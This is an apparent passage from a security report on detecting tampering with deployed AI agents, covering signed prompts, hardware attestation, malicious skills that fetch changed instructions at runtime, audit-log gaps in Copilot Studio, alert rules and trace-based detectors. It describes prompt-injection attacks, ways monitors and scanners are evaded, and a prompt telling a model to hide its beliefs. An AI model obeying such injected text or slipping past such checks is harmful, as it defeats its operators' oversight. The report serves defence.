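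*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes "authenticated prompts", in which software attaches a hash to each message before the model reads it. The hash depends on the message's origin, content and metadata, so the software can reject a message that someone altered on the way. In the paper's example, the user's message carries a hash but the system prompt doesn't, so that arrangement would protect the customer's email about the cracked kettle but not the €100 limit.

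The same proposal includes behaviour certificates, which list what an agent may do. Software outside the model enforces them. If a certificate limited the refund agent to its three tools, that limit would still hold after someone rewrote the agent's prompt. Other parts of A2AS are safety instructions inside the prompt, which an intruder who can edit the prompt can delete. Neelou and colleagues report no measurements and warn that a badly configured certificate can create a false sense of security.

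*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) offers a different kind of evidence, for users who can't inspect an agent at all. It uses hardware attestation to prove that a safety filter ran. The developer puts the filter, whose code is public, into a program that handles all of the agent's input and output. This program starts in an enclave on AWS, which computes the program's hash before the program loads the developer's private agent. For each answer, the enclave issues a signed document containing the program's hash and a hash of the question and answer. The user checks AWS's signature and compares both hashes with values computed from the public code and the conversation.

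Jin and colleagues changed a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100 and the text of the answer in another 100. The check detected every change. Running the filter and the agent in the enclave took 25% to 38% longer, and producing the document added about a tenth of a second. The enclave needed a server that cost $0.192 an hour, or about $140 for a month of continuous use. An ordinary small server cost about one cent an hour, or about $8 a month.

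The hardware never measures the agent itself, because the developer wants to keep it private, so the proof would still be valid if someone changed the refund limit. The shop doesn't need to hide its own prompt from itself, so it could put the approved prompt into the measured program and rebuild the program after each edit. The proof also doesn't show that the filter works well. In the same study, a filter based on Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise the method as proof of safety.

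### Errors that people sign

If the builder types €1,000 by mistake and the manager doesn't notice, the shop has a valid signature on the wrong limit, and every later check will enforce that limit.

Chen and colleagues measured this kind of failure in a related setting. One model read a user's request, listed its requirements and passed the list to other models, which proposed a decision. Software signed the list and later checked the decision against it. In runs with Qwen3 8B, signed lists cut the share of attacks that led to a forbidden decision from 69.4% to 9.0%. With signing, attacks that altered the list between models never led to a violation.

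The researchers then placed one hostile line where the first model would read it before the software signed the list.

| Model | Forbidden decisions without the hostile line (%) | With the hostile line (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 14.6 | 37.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1 | 63.9 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 16.7 | 97.2 |

In every forbidden decision under this attack, the list was already wrong when the software signed it. The percentages don't apply to the refund agent, where a person approves a stored configuration instead of a model extracting a list. But the manager could also sign a configuration that is already wrong. The refund case is closer to the experiment if the manager signs after reading a model's summary of the changes, so the manager should read the changed lines directly.

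Simple rules in code can help before signing, such as one that refuses any refund limit above €100. Chen and colleagues found that, on the same runs, fixed rules caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a model acting as checker caught 59.0%. In their tests, a stricter set of checks before signing blocked all the forbidden decisions caused by the hostile line, but it also refused between 11.1% and 45.8% of harmless requests, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues derived the word lists in these checks from the attacks themselves, so a new attack would probably get past them more often. A rule about one number in one field is much easier to get right, and anyone genuinely raising the limit would then have to change the rule too.

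### Instructions that arrive while the agent runs

A correct, approved and signed configuration can still have the agent load part of its instructions from another address. A hash of the configuration then covers the address but not the text stored there.

In June 2026 AIR, which sells security products for agents, demonstrated this with a skill advertised as a way to build web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) retraces the test from AIR's report and the records on GitHub. The skill contained no harmful code, but it referred the agent to an outside page, owned by AIR, for setup instructions. At first the page led to Google's real site, according to *26 000 ИИ-агентов скачали «полезный инструмент»* (Antipov, 2026). After people had installed the skill, AIR left it unchanged but edited the page to tell agents to download and run a script.

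AIR had good reason to expect people to trust the skill. A popular GitHub collection, with 156 packages and about 36,000 stars, had accepted it within days, and AIR had advertised it on Instagram. Antipov reports that scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and others connected to the skill directory skills.sh, rated it safe because they read the skill's files but did not open the linked page. As Hoppe puts it, "Review Time and Runtime Are Two Different Moments". Three months later the file was still available in the collection.

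AIR writes in a later post, *Plugin4Shell*, that it "seized control of over 26,000 agents". The Hacker News (2026) reports only that the skill reached roughly 26,000. The script only collected the user's email address, so "seized control" describes what a hostile script could have done. AIR used the addresses to count the agents and has published no independent confirmation of the total. The total matters less than the method, since even one agent that followed the changed page would show that a hash of the skill was not enough.

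AIR reports that some of these agents were on corporate accounts. It did not test an agent-building platform, but the same gap exists there. For example, Copilot Studio fetches tool descriptions from MCP servers. If the refund agent used a courier's MCP server to track parcels, its approved configuration might contain only the server's address.

The shop can close much of the gap by saving the descriptions during the review and including them in the approved configuration. At the start of each session, the checker compares the incoming descriptions with the saved ones and stops the agent if they differ. If the courier often rewords its descriptions, the agent will stop often, and the shop may decide that a simple parcel lookup isn't worth the trouble. For documentation pages, the shop can save a copy next to the agent and block access to the original. The copy will go out of date, but changes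 to the original won't reach the agent.

Antipov recommends checking outside pages again whenever they change. This is less dependable than using a saved copy, because a site can show the checker a harmless page. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a discovery by the company Manifold Security that 349 skills referred to web addresses meant only as placeholders, which were redirecting visitors to scams. The redirects were cloaked, meaning that only some visitors saw the harmful content. Manifold saw them on macOS, but a checking program on a different kind of computer might have received a harmless page.

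Attackers also change the packages themselves. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes research by Zenity Labs on attackers who copied existing skills and later added code that stole credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though a download does not always mean a victim. A hash check can detect the added code because it changes the file. Companies that approve one exact version and refuse all others would not receive the new code.

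An agent has to actually refuse code that doesn't match the approved version. AIR found in September 2026 that four widely used coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the approved version of a plugin but never verified that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code while the record still showed the approved version. AIR sells a product that it says protects against the flaw, but it also says the real fix has to come from updates to the agents.

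The shop can test its check in a few minutes by changing €100 to €900 in a copy of the refund agent and seeing whether the run stops. It should then change a tool description on a test server and try again. Customers' emails and order records differ on each run, so the shop can't approve their hashes in advance. It has to rely on the refund limit at the payment provider to restrict any refunds the agent might make because of what they contain.

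## Recording changes to agents and raising alerts

If someone raises the refund agent's limit to €900, the check before each run finds a mismatched hash, holds the customer's email and messages the manager. The manager can't tell from the mismatch who raised the limit or when, so the shop also needs an audit log, the platform's record of who changed what and when. In a company that checks its agents less often, an alert based on the log may also be the first sign of tampering.

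A useful entry for the raised limit would contain six items.

| Item | Invented example | What the shop can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The builder's account | Ask the builder |
| When | Monday, 02:14 | See whether the builder was working |
| From where | An internet address abroad | Suspect a stolen password |
| Old value | "Refund up to €100." | Know what to restore |
| New value | "Refund up to €900." | Judge the harm |
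| When it went live | Thursday, 02:20 | Decide which refunds to review |

n8n runs a draft only after someone publishes it, so without the last item, the shop would review three days of correct refunds. The first item helps only if each account belongs to one person. If the two marketing colleagues share a login, the log can't show which of them made a change.

### Storing the log where editors can't change it

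Anyone who can both edit an agent and delete log entries can hide an edit. This combination is easy to create by accident in Dataverse, the Microsoft database service that holds the components of Copilot Studio agents. According to Microsoft's *Manage Dataverse auditing*, anyone with the System Customizer role can turn auditing off. A company might give a reviewer that role to let them read colleagues' connected agents. A separate privilege allows users to delete a record's entire change history. Dataverse can log the deletion, but it doesn't keep the old wording.

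The remedy is to copy each entry promptly to a system that the platform's editors and administrators can't change. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* explains that CloudTrail, the AWS logging service, records changes to Bedrock agents by default, but that customers have to set up a "trail" to get a lasting copy in storage they choose. That storage can belong to a separate AWS account whose administrators don't build agents. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes signed hashes that reveal whether someone altered or deleted a log file after delivery. The hashes can't restore the file, and they help only if someone runs the check.

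Switching off a log should raise its own alert. Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, has an alert called *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* that covers the log of requests to models on Bedrock. Elastic gives it a risk score of 73, compared with 47 for an edit to an agent.

### How Elastic's rule for Bedrock agents works

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Agent or Action Group Manipulation* (2026) contains the full text of the rule for edited agents, which dates from 4 June 2026. Every five minutes, the rule searches new CloudTrail entries for eight actions.

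| What changes | Actions that the rule watches |
|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | `UpdateAgent` |
| Its tools | `CreateAgentActionGroup`, `UpdateAgentActionGroup` |
| The other agents it works with | `AssociateAgentCollaborator`, `UpdateAgentCollaborator` |
| The version that an application reaches | `CreateAgentAlias`, `UpdateAgentAlias` |
| The draft, which becomes ready to run | `PrepareAgent` |

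Developers adjust prompts all the time, so alerting on every such action would give staff too many alerts to review. The rule therefore raises an alert only if the account that made the change hasn't performed any of the eight actions in the previous seven days. If the refund agent ran on Bedrock and its builder edited it every other day, her edits would cause no alerts, but an edit from a marketing colleague's account would cause one within minutes of reaching the log.

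This makes the rule good at catching a stolen account that doesn't normally change agents, but it would miss one that belongs to an active builder. The rule also stops raising alerts for an account after the first one, because the account then counts as familiar, so investigators should list everything the account did, not only the action in the alert. A builder who edits agents once a month sets off the rule every month.

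An edit to a Bedrock agent's draft doesn't affect customers until someone prepares the draft and, if the shop's website calls a fixed version, moves the alias. Elastic therefore tells investigators to look for a `PrepareAgent` action after the edit. If there isn't one, they have time to ask the builder what happened. If someone has prepared the draft and moved the alias, customers may already be talking to the altered agent, so it makes sense to stop it before asking the builder.

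The rule doesn't cover the creation of new agents, which Elastic considers a weaker sign of trouble. A new agent has no users yet, while people already trust the refund agent and send it work. A new agent can still be dangerous if someone gives it access to company data, so a separate Elastic rule, *AWS Bedrock Agent Created by IAM User or Root*, covers agent creation. That rule excludes accounts with temporary roles, which automated release programs typically use.

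The main rule doesn't cover changes to knowledge sources, shared prompt templates, guardrails or the Lambda code behind a tool. For knowledge sources, Elastic has two related rules. *AWS Bedrock Knowledge Base or RAG Data Source Tampering* flags added, deleted or redirected documents, and *AWS Bedrock Third-Party or External Knowledge Base Associated to Agent* flags a newly attached collection. For guardrails, AWS points customers to GuardDuty, its threat detection service, which can flag someone who logs in from a new location and removes guardrails.

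AgentCore needs its own alert rules, because Elastic's rule filters on Bedrock's service name and a sample log entry from AWS shows AgentCore under a different one. A company that moved its agents to AgentCore and kept the old rule would probably get no alerts, which would look like a sign that nothing was wrong.

CloudTrail entries also omit the old value, because each one describes a request for a change. In its guide, Elastic assumes that the entry contains the new instructions and tells investigators to read them. AWS's guide has no sample entry for an edited agent, and AWS redacts the contents of some other entries, so customers should check on a test agent whether the instructions appear. AWS Config, a separate service that records how resources are set up, can supply earlier settings for some parts of an agent system. AWS added Bedrock flow aliases and AgentCore endpoints to it in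 June (AWS, 2026), and flows and prompt versions in September (AWS, 2026). Neither update added Bedrock agents, so a company has to get their old instructions from its saved copy of the approved version.

### Matching alerts to approved changes

Elastic warns that routine releases will cause false alarms. Under the rule's logic, some release programs cause more of them than people do. A program often takes on a temporary role for each release, and AWS includes the session name in the account's identity. If the program uses a new session name every time, the rule treats it as a new account every time.

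Elastic's guide allows companies to exempt such programs. That is the quickest fix, but it leaves a powerful account unmonitored. The attacker at Defang labelled malicious code as a release, and such an exemption would hide that kind of activity.

Matching each alert to an approved change request is safer. The request names the agent, the account that will make the change, the planned time and the hash of the approved configuration. When an alert arrives, a program looks for a matching request and computes the hash of the version that went live. It closes the alert only if all the details match, including the hash. The hash is essential because a program that checked only the agent and time would also close alerts about tampering during a planned release.

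Suppose a company has 50 agents, releases each one twice a month and gets one alert per release. At 15 minutes each, the 100 alerts would take its staff 25 hours a month. If matching alerts to planned changes closes 97 of them, the remaining three would take 45 minutes. Those three might be an urgent fix that nobody wrote up, a release that went out a day late and an edit that nobody can explain. The numbers are invented, and Elastic gives no false alarm rate for its rule, but matching saves a lot of time whenever most changes are planned.

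Matching fails if the account that releases an agent can also approve requests. For urgent corrections, the company can let the builder publish at once and leave the alert open until someone else approves the change.

### Datadog's tests of Copilot Studio

All of this depends on the platform logging the change. In August 2025, researchers at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, noticed that some changes to Copilot Studio agents were missing from Microsoft's audit log. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes their test. The researchers created a new agent, changed its authentication and conversation logging settings, shared it with other users and published it. After 30 minutes, the log contained the agent's creation and a general type of event, but none of the four later changes, and nothing more had appeared after 24 hours.

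Datadog reported the gap on 2 September. Microsoft reproduced it by 15 September, rated it "Important" and fixed it by 5 October, and Datadog then found all four changes in the log. On 13 November, Datadog told Microsoft that two of the four were missing from the log again. Datadog had also reported a fifth event. Microsoft replied that it was logging that event as intended, and it corrected the documentation.

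| Change to the agent | September 2025 | October 2025 | Later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication settings | Not logged | Logged | Occasionally or not at all |
| Conversation logging settings | Not logged | Logged | Occasionally or not at all |
| Sharing with other users | Not logged | Logged | Logged |
| Publication | Not logged | Logged | Logged |

In December Microsoft said a further fix was coming, targeted for 15 January 2026. On 16 January Datadog saw one of the two events appear some of the time. Microsoft asked for more data, and on 2 March it replied that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog published its findings on 10 March and said the two events were still unreliable.

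The first gap is well established, since Microsoft confirmed it. The second rests mainly on Datadog's tests, and Datadog doesn't say how often it repeated each change. Both companies could be right if the fault depends on the customer's setup. The log may also have recorded the changes under the wrong name. In a forum post, *Copilot Studio Auditing*, sachinajjaplar (2026) reported that the log recorded a change to an agent's authentication as a change to its icon. If that happened in Datadog's tests too, a search for the correct name would have found nothing. One user's test is weak evidence, though, and Datadog doesn't mention icon events.

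The two unreliable events are also the most worrying to lose. During the original gap, someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous visitors and turned off the record of its conversations without leaving an entry for either change. Datadog doesn't report that anyone did this. Datadog's alert for the second change, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Studio Application Insights logging modified*, can't fire if the event never arrives.

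Datadog suggests that customers check who signed in to Copilot Studio during the gap, but many had little time to do so. According to Microsoft's *Search the audit log*, the standard subscription keeps entries for 180 days. Entries from before 11 September 2025 had therefore expired by the day Datadog published, and the remaining entries up to 25 September expired within the next two weeks. Companies that had copied their logs to their own storage could still check the expired entries.

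### What Microsoft's log shows about edited instructions

The most important change to detect for redirection is an edit to an agent's instructions, but none of Datadog's four changes was of this kind. Microsoft lists separate events for a new name, a new icon and a new authentication setting, but none for new instructions. The closest is `BotComponentUpdate`, which records a change to a component "such as a topic or skill". The forum user believes that this event covers edits to instructions, tools and knowledge sources. If so, an alert on it would fire for harmless edits, such as typo corrections, as well as for edits that redirect the agent.

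The documented fields for such an event include the time, the user, the agent, the component and "details of the updated properties". Only the organisation's identifier is mandatory, so an entry without a user would still be valid. The IP address isn't among the listed fields, although Microsoft's search screen has a column for it. Publication is a separate event, so an investigator has to match the edit to the next publication to work out when the edit went live.

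It is harder to establish whether the entry contains the old and new wording. Two Datadog alerts show that some events include a new value. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Studio agent access control policy set to open* reads the new sharing policy from the event, and *Microsoft 365 Copilot Studio agent sign-in topic modified* reads whether someone switched a sign-in step on or off. But these settings are short, and a system prompt may run to several pages.

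Microsoft has meanwhile been removing detail from the central log. Microsoft (2017), in a list of retired features that it still updates, announced that Dataverse would stop sending old and new values to Purview, where customers search the log, from May 2026. A notice reposted by itelio gives a later date of 12 June. Microsoft says these values can leak personal or business data, which is a fair concern because a log full of old prompts would be valuable to an attacker. Microsoft doesn't say whether the events that Copilot Studio itself sends will lose their values too.

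Dataverse's audit log keeps both the old and new values when a field changes. Microsoft documents a Dataverse table for Copilot Studio's components, so a company can try turning on auditing for that table. It has to enable auditing for the environment, the table and the column. Dataverse cuts off long values after about 5,000 characters, so if someone edits only the last paragraph of a longer prompt, the old and new values can look identical.

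Other Microsoft agents may have even less of a record. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* describes tests in which the log covered only administrative changes to Copilot Studio agents. It omitted Microsoft's prebuilt agents, SharePoint agents and agents from other companies.

### A test of the log that any organisation can run

Datadog's method works on any platform and needs no special skill. The tester creates an agent with no real data or credentials, makes one harmless change of each kind, and writes down the exact time of each.

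| Kind of change | Harmless version |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Add the sentence "This is test 1." |
| Model | Switch to another approved model |
| Tool | Reword a tool's description |
| Knowledge source | Attach a blank document |
| Safety setting | Make one filter stricter |
| Authentication | Switch to another sign-in method |
| Sharing | Share the agent with one colleague |
| Conversation logging | Send the record to a second test log |
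| Credential | Replace one dummy key with another |
| Publication | Publish the result |

The tester then waits for the entry to appear. Microsoft says entries for its core services typically appear after 60 to 90 minutes, but others can take longer, and it guarantees no specific time. Datadog's 24 hours is a sensible minimum wait there. The delay also limits how much harm an alert can prevent. If the refund agent handled 20 emails an hour, it could answer 30 under altered rules before an entry delayed by 90 minutes reached anyone.

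After the wait, the tester lists every event from the test period and matches them to the changes by time. Searching for expected event names is riskier, because Microsoft's search returns nothing if a name is slightly wrong, and Microsoft's list and Datadog's article give different names for the event about conversation logging. One change can produce several events, so the tester should count the changes that have at least one event, and then how many of those events contain each of the six items in the refund example. Copilot Studio recorded none of the four changes in Datadog's September test, all four in October and two in November.

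Those scores are a good reason to repeat the test every month and after major updates. It also helps to repeat each change several times within a test. If a platform logs a change only half the time, a single attempt has a 50% chance of missing the fault, but five attempts have only about a 3% chance. If the platform loses one entry in ten, it takes 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5%, which is only practical with a script.

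The tester should also make some changes through the platform's API, since a platform may log those differently from changes made on screen. Finally, the tester should check whether an alert reaches a person. For Elastic's rule, the test has to use an account that hasn't changed an agent in the past week, because the rule is designed not to alert on accounts that have.

If a change doesn't appear in the log, the company can report the gap to the supplier and, in the meantime, compare the agent's exported settings with the approved version every few minutes. It can also limit permission to make that change to a few people.

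### Changes that bypass the platform

Even a platform with a perfect score records only the edits that pass through it. If an intruder writes a new refund limit directly into n8n's database, the workflow changes but n8n does not log an edit. The flaw in McKinsey's Lilli would have allowed this kind of change, according to CodeWall.

The database can keep its own log of changes, but SQLite, n8n's default, has no user accounts or built-in audit log, so the shop would have to move to a database server such as PostgreSQL. It could then give n8n and the server administrator separate accounts and record every write to the table of workflows. Any write from the administrator's account would be suspicious in itself, though one from n8n's own account would still look normal.

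Comparing the records solves much of that problem. The program that checks the refund agent's hash can also detect when the hash has changed since its last check and search n8n's records for a publication that explains the change. A changed workflow with no matching publication suggests that someone bypassed the platform, unless the shop has just upgraded n8n.

An intruder who controls the whole server can also stop the logging, as one did on a Langflow decoy. The shop can limit the loss by sending each log entry to another machine as soon as the server writes it. The server should also send that machine a short signal every minute, and the machine should raise an alarm when the signals stop. Most of those alarms will come from restarts and network faults, but a person has to check each one. An intruder can also avoid the alarm by keeping the signals going.

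Customers of a hosted platform can't log changes to the supplier's database, but they can export their agents on a schedule, compare the exports with the audit log and ask the supplier to explain any change missing from the log.

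## Detecting a changed agent from its behaviour

An intruder who controls the platform's server can bypass both the audit log and the hash check, which may leave the agent's behaviour as the only evidence of a change. An operator can compare the execution traces of real runs with traces recorded when the agent was sound, or give the agent fixed test tasks on a schedule and compare its answers.

Traces cover everything customers ask, but nobody has worked out the right responses in advance. Test tasks have known answers but cover only the cases someone thought to include. Users noticed Grok's absurd answers in May 2025 without either method, but a raised refund limit is harder to notice because the agent still writes polite, sensible emails.

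### Learning the usual order of tool calls

An agent that directs clinic patients to the right department normally looks up their symptoms before recommending one. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns such patterns from logs of normal runs. It records each tool's inputs and outputs and the order of the calls. A gateway between the agent and its tools can collect this data, so the operator needs no access to the agent's prompt or reasoning.

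The detector works out which tools normally come before which and cuts each run into short sequences. A language model writes a rule for each sequence and merges the rules that involve the same tools. If one patient with knee pain and another with arm pain both went to orthopaedics, the merged rule accepts either symptom. The detector flags a new run if it contains a sequence that has never occurred, or if the content of a familiar sequence breaks the rule, for example if the agent sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

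Liu and colleagues tested the detector on the clinic agent and on an agent that files purchase requests, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs of each. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the detector caught 96% of the abnormal clinic runs and 93% of the abnormal purchasing runs. The paper does not report the false positive rate, the share of normal runs wrongly flagged, but it can be calculated from the other figures. In the clinic test, 96.7% of the flagged runs were abnormal, so the detector must also have flagged about 10 of the 300 normal test runs, or 3%. The same calculation gives 7% for the purchasing agent. With a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the calculated rate for the clinic agent is 36%, so the result depends heavily on the model that applies the rules.

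### Tracing where each value came from

When an agent pays a bill, the payment is probably genuine if the user typed the account number, but it deserves a closer look if the number came from a stranger's email. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this difference to decide whether an agent may go ahead with an action. The system records whether each value the agent passes to a tool came from the user, a trusted tool or an untrusted source.

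A statistical classifier trained on normal and attacked runs examines the sources and the order of the calls, then allows the action, blocks it or marks it as unclear. For unclear actions, the system checks whether sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, have appeared in earlier normal runs. A language model decides the remaining cases by comparing the action with the user's request. In the main test, only 3.1% of decisions reached the language model, so the average delay was less than a tenth of a second per run.

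Sequeira and colleagues collected 3,299 normal and 2,081 attacked runs from seven agents that did jobs such as banking, travel booking and shopping. The system blocked 96.8% of the attacks and wrongly stopped 3.6% of the normal runs. On two older sets of tasks that were not used in training, it blocked 90.9% of the attacks but wrongly stopped 35.6% of the normal runs. Many of the older tasks tell the agent to take every detail from a file, which resembles an attack because users supplied some details themselves in most of the training runs.

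The paper's abstract gives better figures for the older tasks, with 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of normal runs allowed. Sequeira and colleagues got these figures by testing a rule-based version on the same runs they had fitted it to. When they held some runs back for testing, it blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of normal runs. The lower figures are the better guide because a company's own agent will keep receiving new kinds of request.

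Agent-Sentry has a further weakness against redirection because some of its evidence depends on the system prompt, the same text that a redirection changes. It adds instructions to that prompt asking the agent to report where each value came from. It cross-checks these reports against what the tools returned, but Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the dependence without removing it.

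### Reading the content of the calls

A shop might prefer to monitor only which tools its agent calls, since the calls' content includes customers' emails and orders. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (May 2026) measured how much worse a detector performs without that content. A detector's score is how often it ranks a random attacked run as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. A detector that used only tool names, reply lengths and a short code computed from the inputs scored 0.64. The same type of detector scored 0.917 when it had the text of the inputs and replies.

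Zavrak's main data set, RAS-Eval, has 605 normal and 3,797 attacked runs. The best classifier on this set scored 0.975, catching 92.7% of the attacked runs and wrongly flagging 7.1% of the normal ones. On ATBench, a set of about 1,000 shorter and more varied runs, the same method caught 64.3% and wrongly flagged 27.4%.

The way researchers divide their data can make a detector look much better than it is. When the same tasks appeared in both training and test runs, the detector without content scored 0.898 instead of 0.64. It had learned to recognise the tasks, which would not help with new ones. A company considering a detector should ask whether it was tested on tasks that were absent from its training data.

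Even the better figures may be too high. All the attacked runs in RAS-Eval came from one language model, while the normal runs came from eight. Zavrak warns that the detector may partly recognise that model's writing style instead of the attacks.

The detectors also need different preparation. Zavrak's best classifier learns from labelled examples of attacks, which a small shop won't have for its refund agent. According to Zavrak, TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario. TraceAegis builds these templates itself, but someone has to supply past runs of that agent and vouch that they are normal.

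### The detector that flagged two-thirds of normal runs

Zavrak also mentions an earlier detector with a false positive rate of 66.7%. This matches the results Del Rosario (2026) reports in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, where the detector labelled 10 of 15 normal runs as malicious and the other five as "suspicious". It caught 9 of 15 attacks. With only 15 normal runs, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%, but even 40% is too high for automatic blocking.

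Del Rosario describes the detector as a language model with 8 billion parameters, though Zavrak's table lists it as based on decision trees. The model was further trained on 80,851 examples, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks, and Del Rosario blames that imbalance for the false alarms. It flagged a job that queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, which is much like the refund agent's normal work.

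Del Rosario then added two worked examples and a reminder that most business workflows are harmless, and tested the same 30 runs again, but the results did not change. The model had answered 74% of a set of multiple-choice security questions correctly, so a good score on such questions is poor evidence that a model can judge real traces.

### Hidden instructions and changed settings

None of these four studies measured how well a detector catches an edited system prompt. Sequeira and colleagues tested only prompt injection and explicitly assumed that the system prompt and the tools' code are trustworthy. Zavrak's main data contain altered tool inputs and replies, and ATBench adds other attacks, including prompt injection. Del Rosario used traces of attacks such as stolen credentials and data sent to outsiders. The TraceAegis benchmark consists of improper user requests and false or malicious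 tool replies.

Liu and colleagues came closest to testing a changed configuration in a separate test at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in code. Testers planted material in a file that the agent fetched. In some runs, this led to a simulated change in the agent's local tool settings, and the agent then wrote its report before checking its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 runs with abnormal sequences. Liu and colleagues don't say how many of the 140 involved changed settings, or how many normal runs TraceAegis flagged.

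These detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how often redirection would be detected. A planted instruction often makes an agent do something outside its job, such as sending data to a stranger, whereas an agent with an edited refund limit still does its usual job under a different rule.

### From 2 alerts a day to 11

An imperfect detector can still reveal a changed agent if the operator counts its alerts. Suppose an agent makes 200 runs a day, and its detector flags 1% of normal runs and 90% of altered ones. The operator normally gets about 2 alerts a day. If someone changes the agent so that 5% of its runs are altered, the daily count rises to about 11 alerts, with 9 from the 10 altered runs and about 2 from the other 190.

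| Change to the agent | Altered runs a day | Alerts from altered runs | Alerts from normal runs | Total alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Alters 5% of runs | 10 | 9.0 | 1.9 | 10.9 |
| Alters one run in a thousand | 0.2 | 0.18 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The operator could set an alarm to go off on any day with 7 or more alerts. If false alerts occur independently, an unchanged agent would trigger the alarm by chance once or twice a year. An agent with 5% of its runs altered would trigger it on about nine days in ten.

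A change that alters one run in a thousand raises the expected number of alerts from 2 to 2.2 a day, while the daily count normally varies by 1 or 2. After eight months, the agent would have made about 50 altered runs, and the operator would have about 45 alerts beyond the expected 500. Chance alone produces an excess that large about one time in 40, and few agents keep the same customers and rules for eight months, so the operator couldn't confidently attribute the excess to tampering.

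Counting each agent's alerts over time reveals broad changes in behaviour but misses rare ones. The counts have to be separate because a company-wide total can hide a change in one agent. If a company's 50 agents together produced about 100 alerts on a normal day, give or take 10, then 9 extra alerts from one changed agent would fall within the normal variation.

Reading each alert can reveal a rare change that counting alerts misses. In the example, about one alert in 12 would come from an altered run. A person who read them all would reach the first such alert after about six days on average, and would then have to recognise what was wrong. At 15 minutes per alert, the work takes half an hour a day for one agent and 25 hours a day for 50 agents, so it makes sense only for agents that can do serious damage, such as those that move money.

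The detectors in the four studies all had false positive rates well above 1%.

| Detector and test | Attacks caught (%) | Normal runs flagged (%) | False alerts per 200 normal runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, clinic agent | 96 | 3 | 7 |
| Liu and colleagues, purchasing agent | 93 | 7 | 14 |
| Sequeira and colleagues, their own tasks | 97 | 4 | 7 |
| Sequeira and colleagues, older tasks not used in training | 91 | 36 | 71 |
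| Zavrak, RAS-Eval | 93 | 7 | 14 |
| Zavrak, ATBench | 64 | 27 | 55 |
| Del Rosario | 60 | 67 | 133 |

At Zavrak's RAS-Eval rates, an agent would produce about 14 alerts on a normal day and 23 if 5% of its runs were altered. The normal count would often vary by 4 either way, so one day with 23 alerts would be suspicious, and three in a row would be strong evidence of a change. A higher false positive rate delays the discovery of a broad change and makes reading every alert much more work.

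### Giving the agent test tasks

The shop can test its refund agent every morning with emails about orders the shop has placed itself. If the shop pays for these orders with a company card, any mistaken refund comes back to it. The returns policy determines the right action in each case, so the shop can check the agent's actions against the policy and ignore differences in wording.

| Test email | Action under the €100 limit | Action if someone raises the limit to €900 |
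|---|---|---|
| Cracked kettle, €34 | Refund | Refund |
| Broken lamp, €100 | Refund | Refund |
| Faulty mixer, €101 | Pass to a colleague | Refund |
| Faulty oven, €850 | Pass to a colleague | Refund |
| Kettle returned after the deadline | Refuse | Refuse |

The mixer and oven tests reveal the raised limit on the first morning, even if few real customers ask for such large refunds. Tests just above and below each limit are therefore more useful than a random sample of old emails. If an edit affected one request in a thousand, a daily random sample of 20 old emails would have only a 2% chance of including an affected one.

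Models make occasional mistakes, so the shop should repeat a failed test before raising an alarm. If an unchanged agent fails 1% of the time, 20 tests a day would produce a failure about every five days, but the same test would rarely fail twice in a row.

General-knowledge questions are poor tests of whether an agent has been changed, because a refund agent with the wrong limit would still answer "What is 2+2?" correctly. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses such questions and compares each answer with four stored ones, but it is meant to detect models with hidden behaviour.

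### Comparing answers that have no single right wording

Many agents write summaries or advice, for which no single answer is correct. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, test whether such answers have shifted by more than chance would explain. They adapted other researchers' method for detecting stolen system prompts.

The tester asks a fixed set of questions several times to record a baseline and asks them again later. Software turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If *μ*₁ is the average vector of the old answers and *μ*₂ that of the new ones, their similarity is

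*s* = (*μ*₁ · *μ*₂) / (|*μ*₁| |*μ*₂|).

If nothing has changed, it shouldn't matter which answers are old and which are new. The software therefore shuffles the old and new answers to each question *N* times and computes the similarity after each shuffle. If *c* of the shuffles give a similarity of *s* or lower, then *p* = *c*/*N*. A small *p* means chance would rarely produce such a large difference. Kröger and Barkett report a change when *p* is below 0.05.

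Researchers tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 with system prompts altered to favour a religion or a conspiracy theory. The conspiracy prompts told the model not to mention its beliefs, and the test questions covered politics in general. Across both experiments, the method detected 407 of 417 changes and raised 5 false alarms in 183 comparisons where nothing had changed.

With Grok 4's real system prompt, the method caught all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in 13 comparisons. All 37 changes were the same edit, which gave the prompt a conservative Christian slant, so the tests show that the method reliably catches that edit but not how well it would detect other edits. The researchers could not test the May 2025 edit because xAI never published its text.

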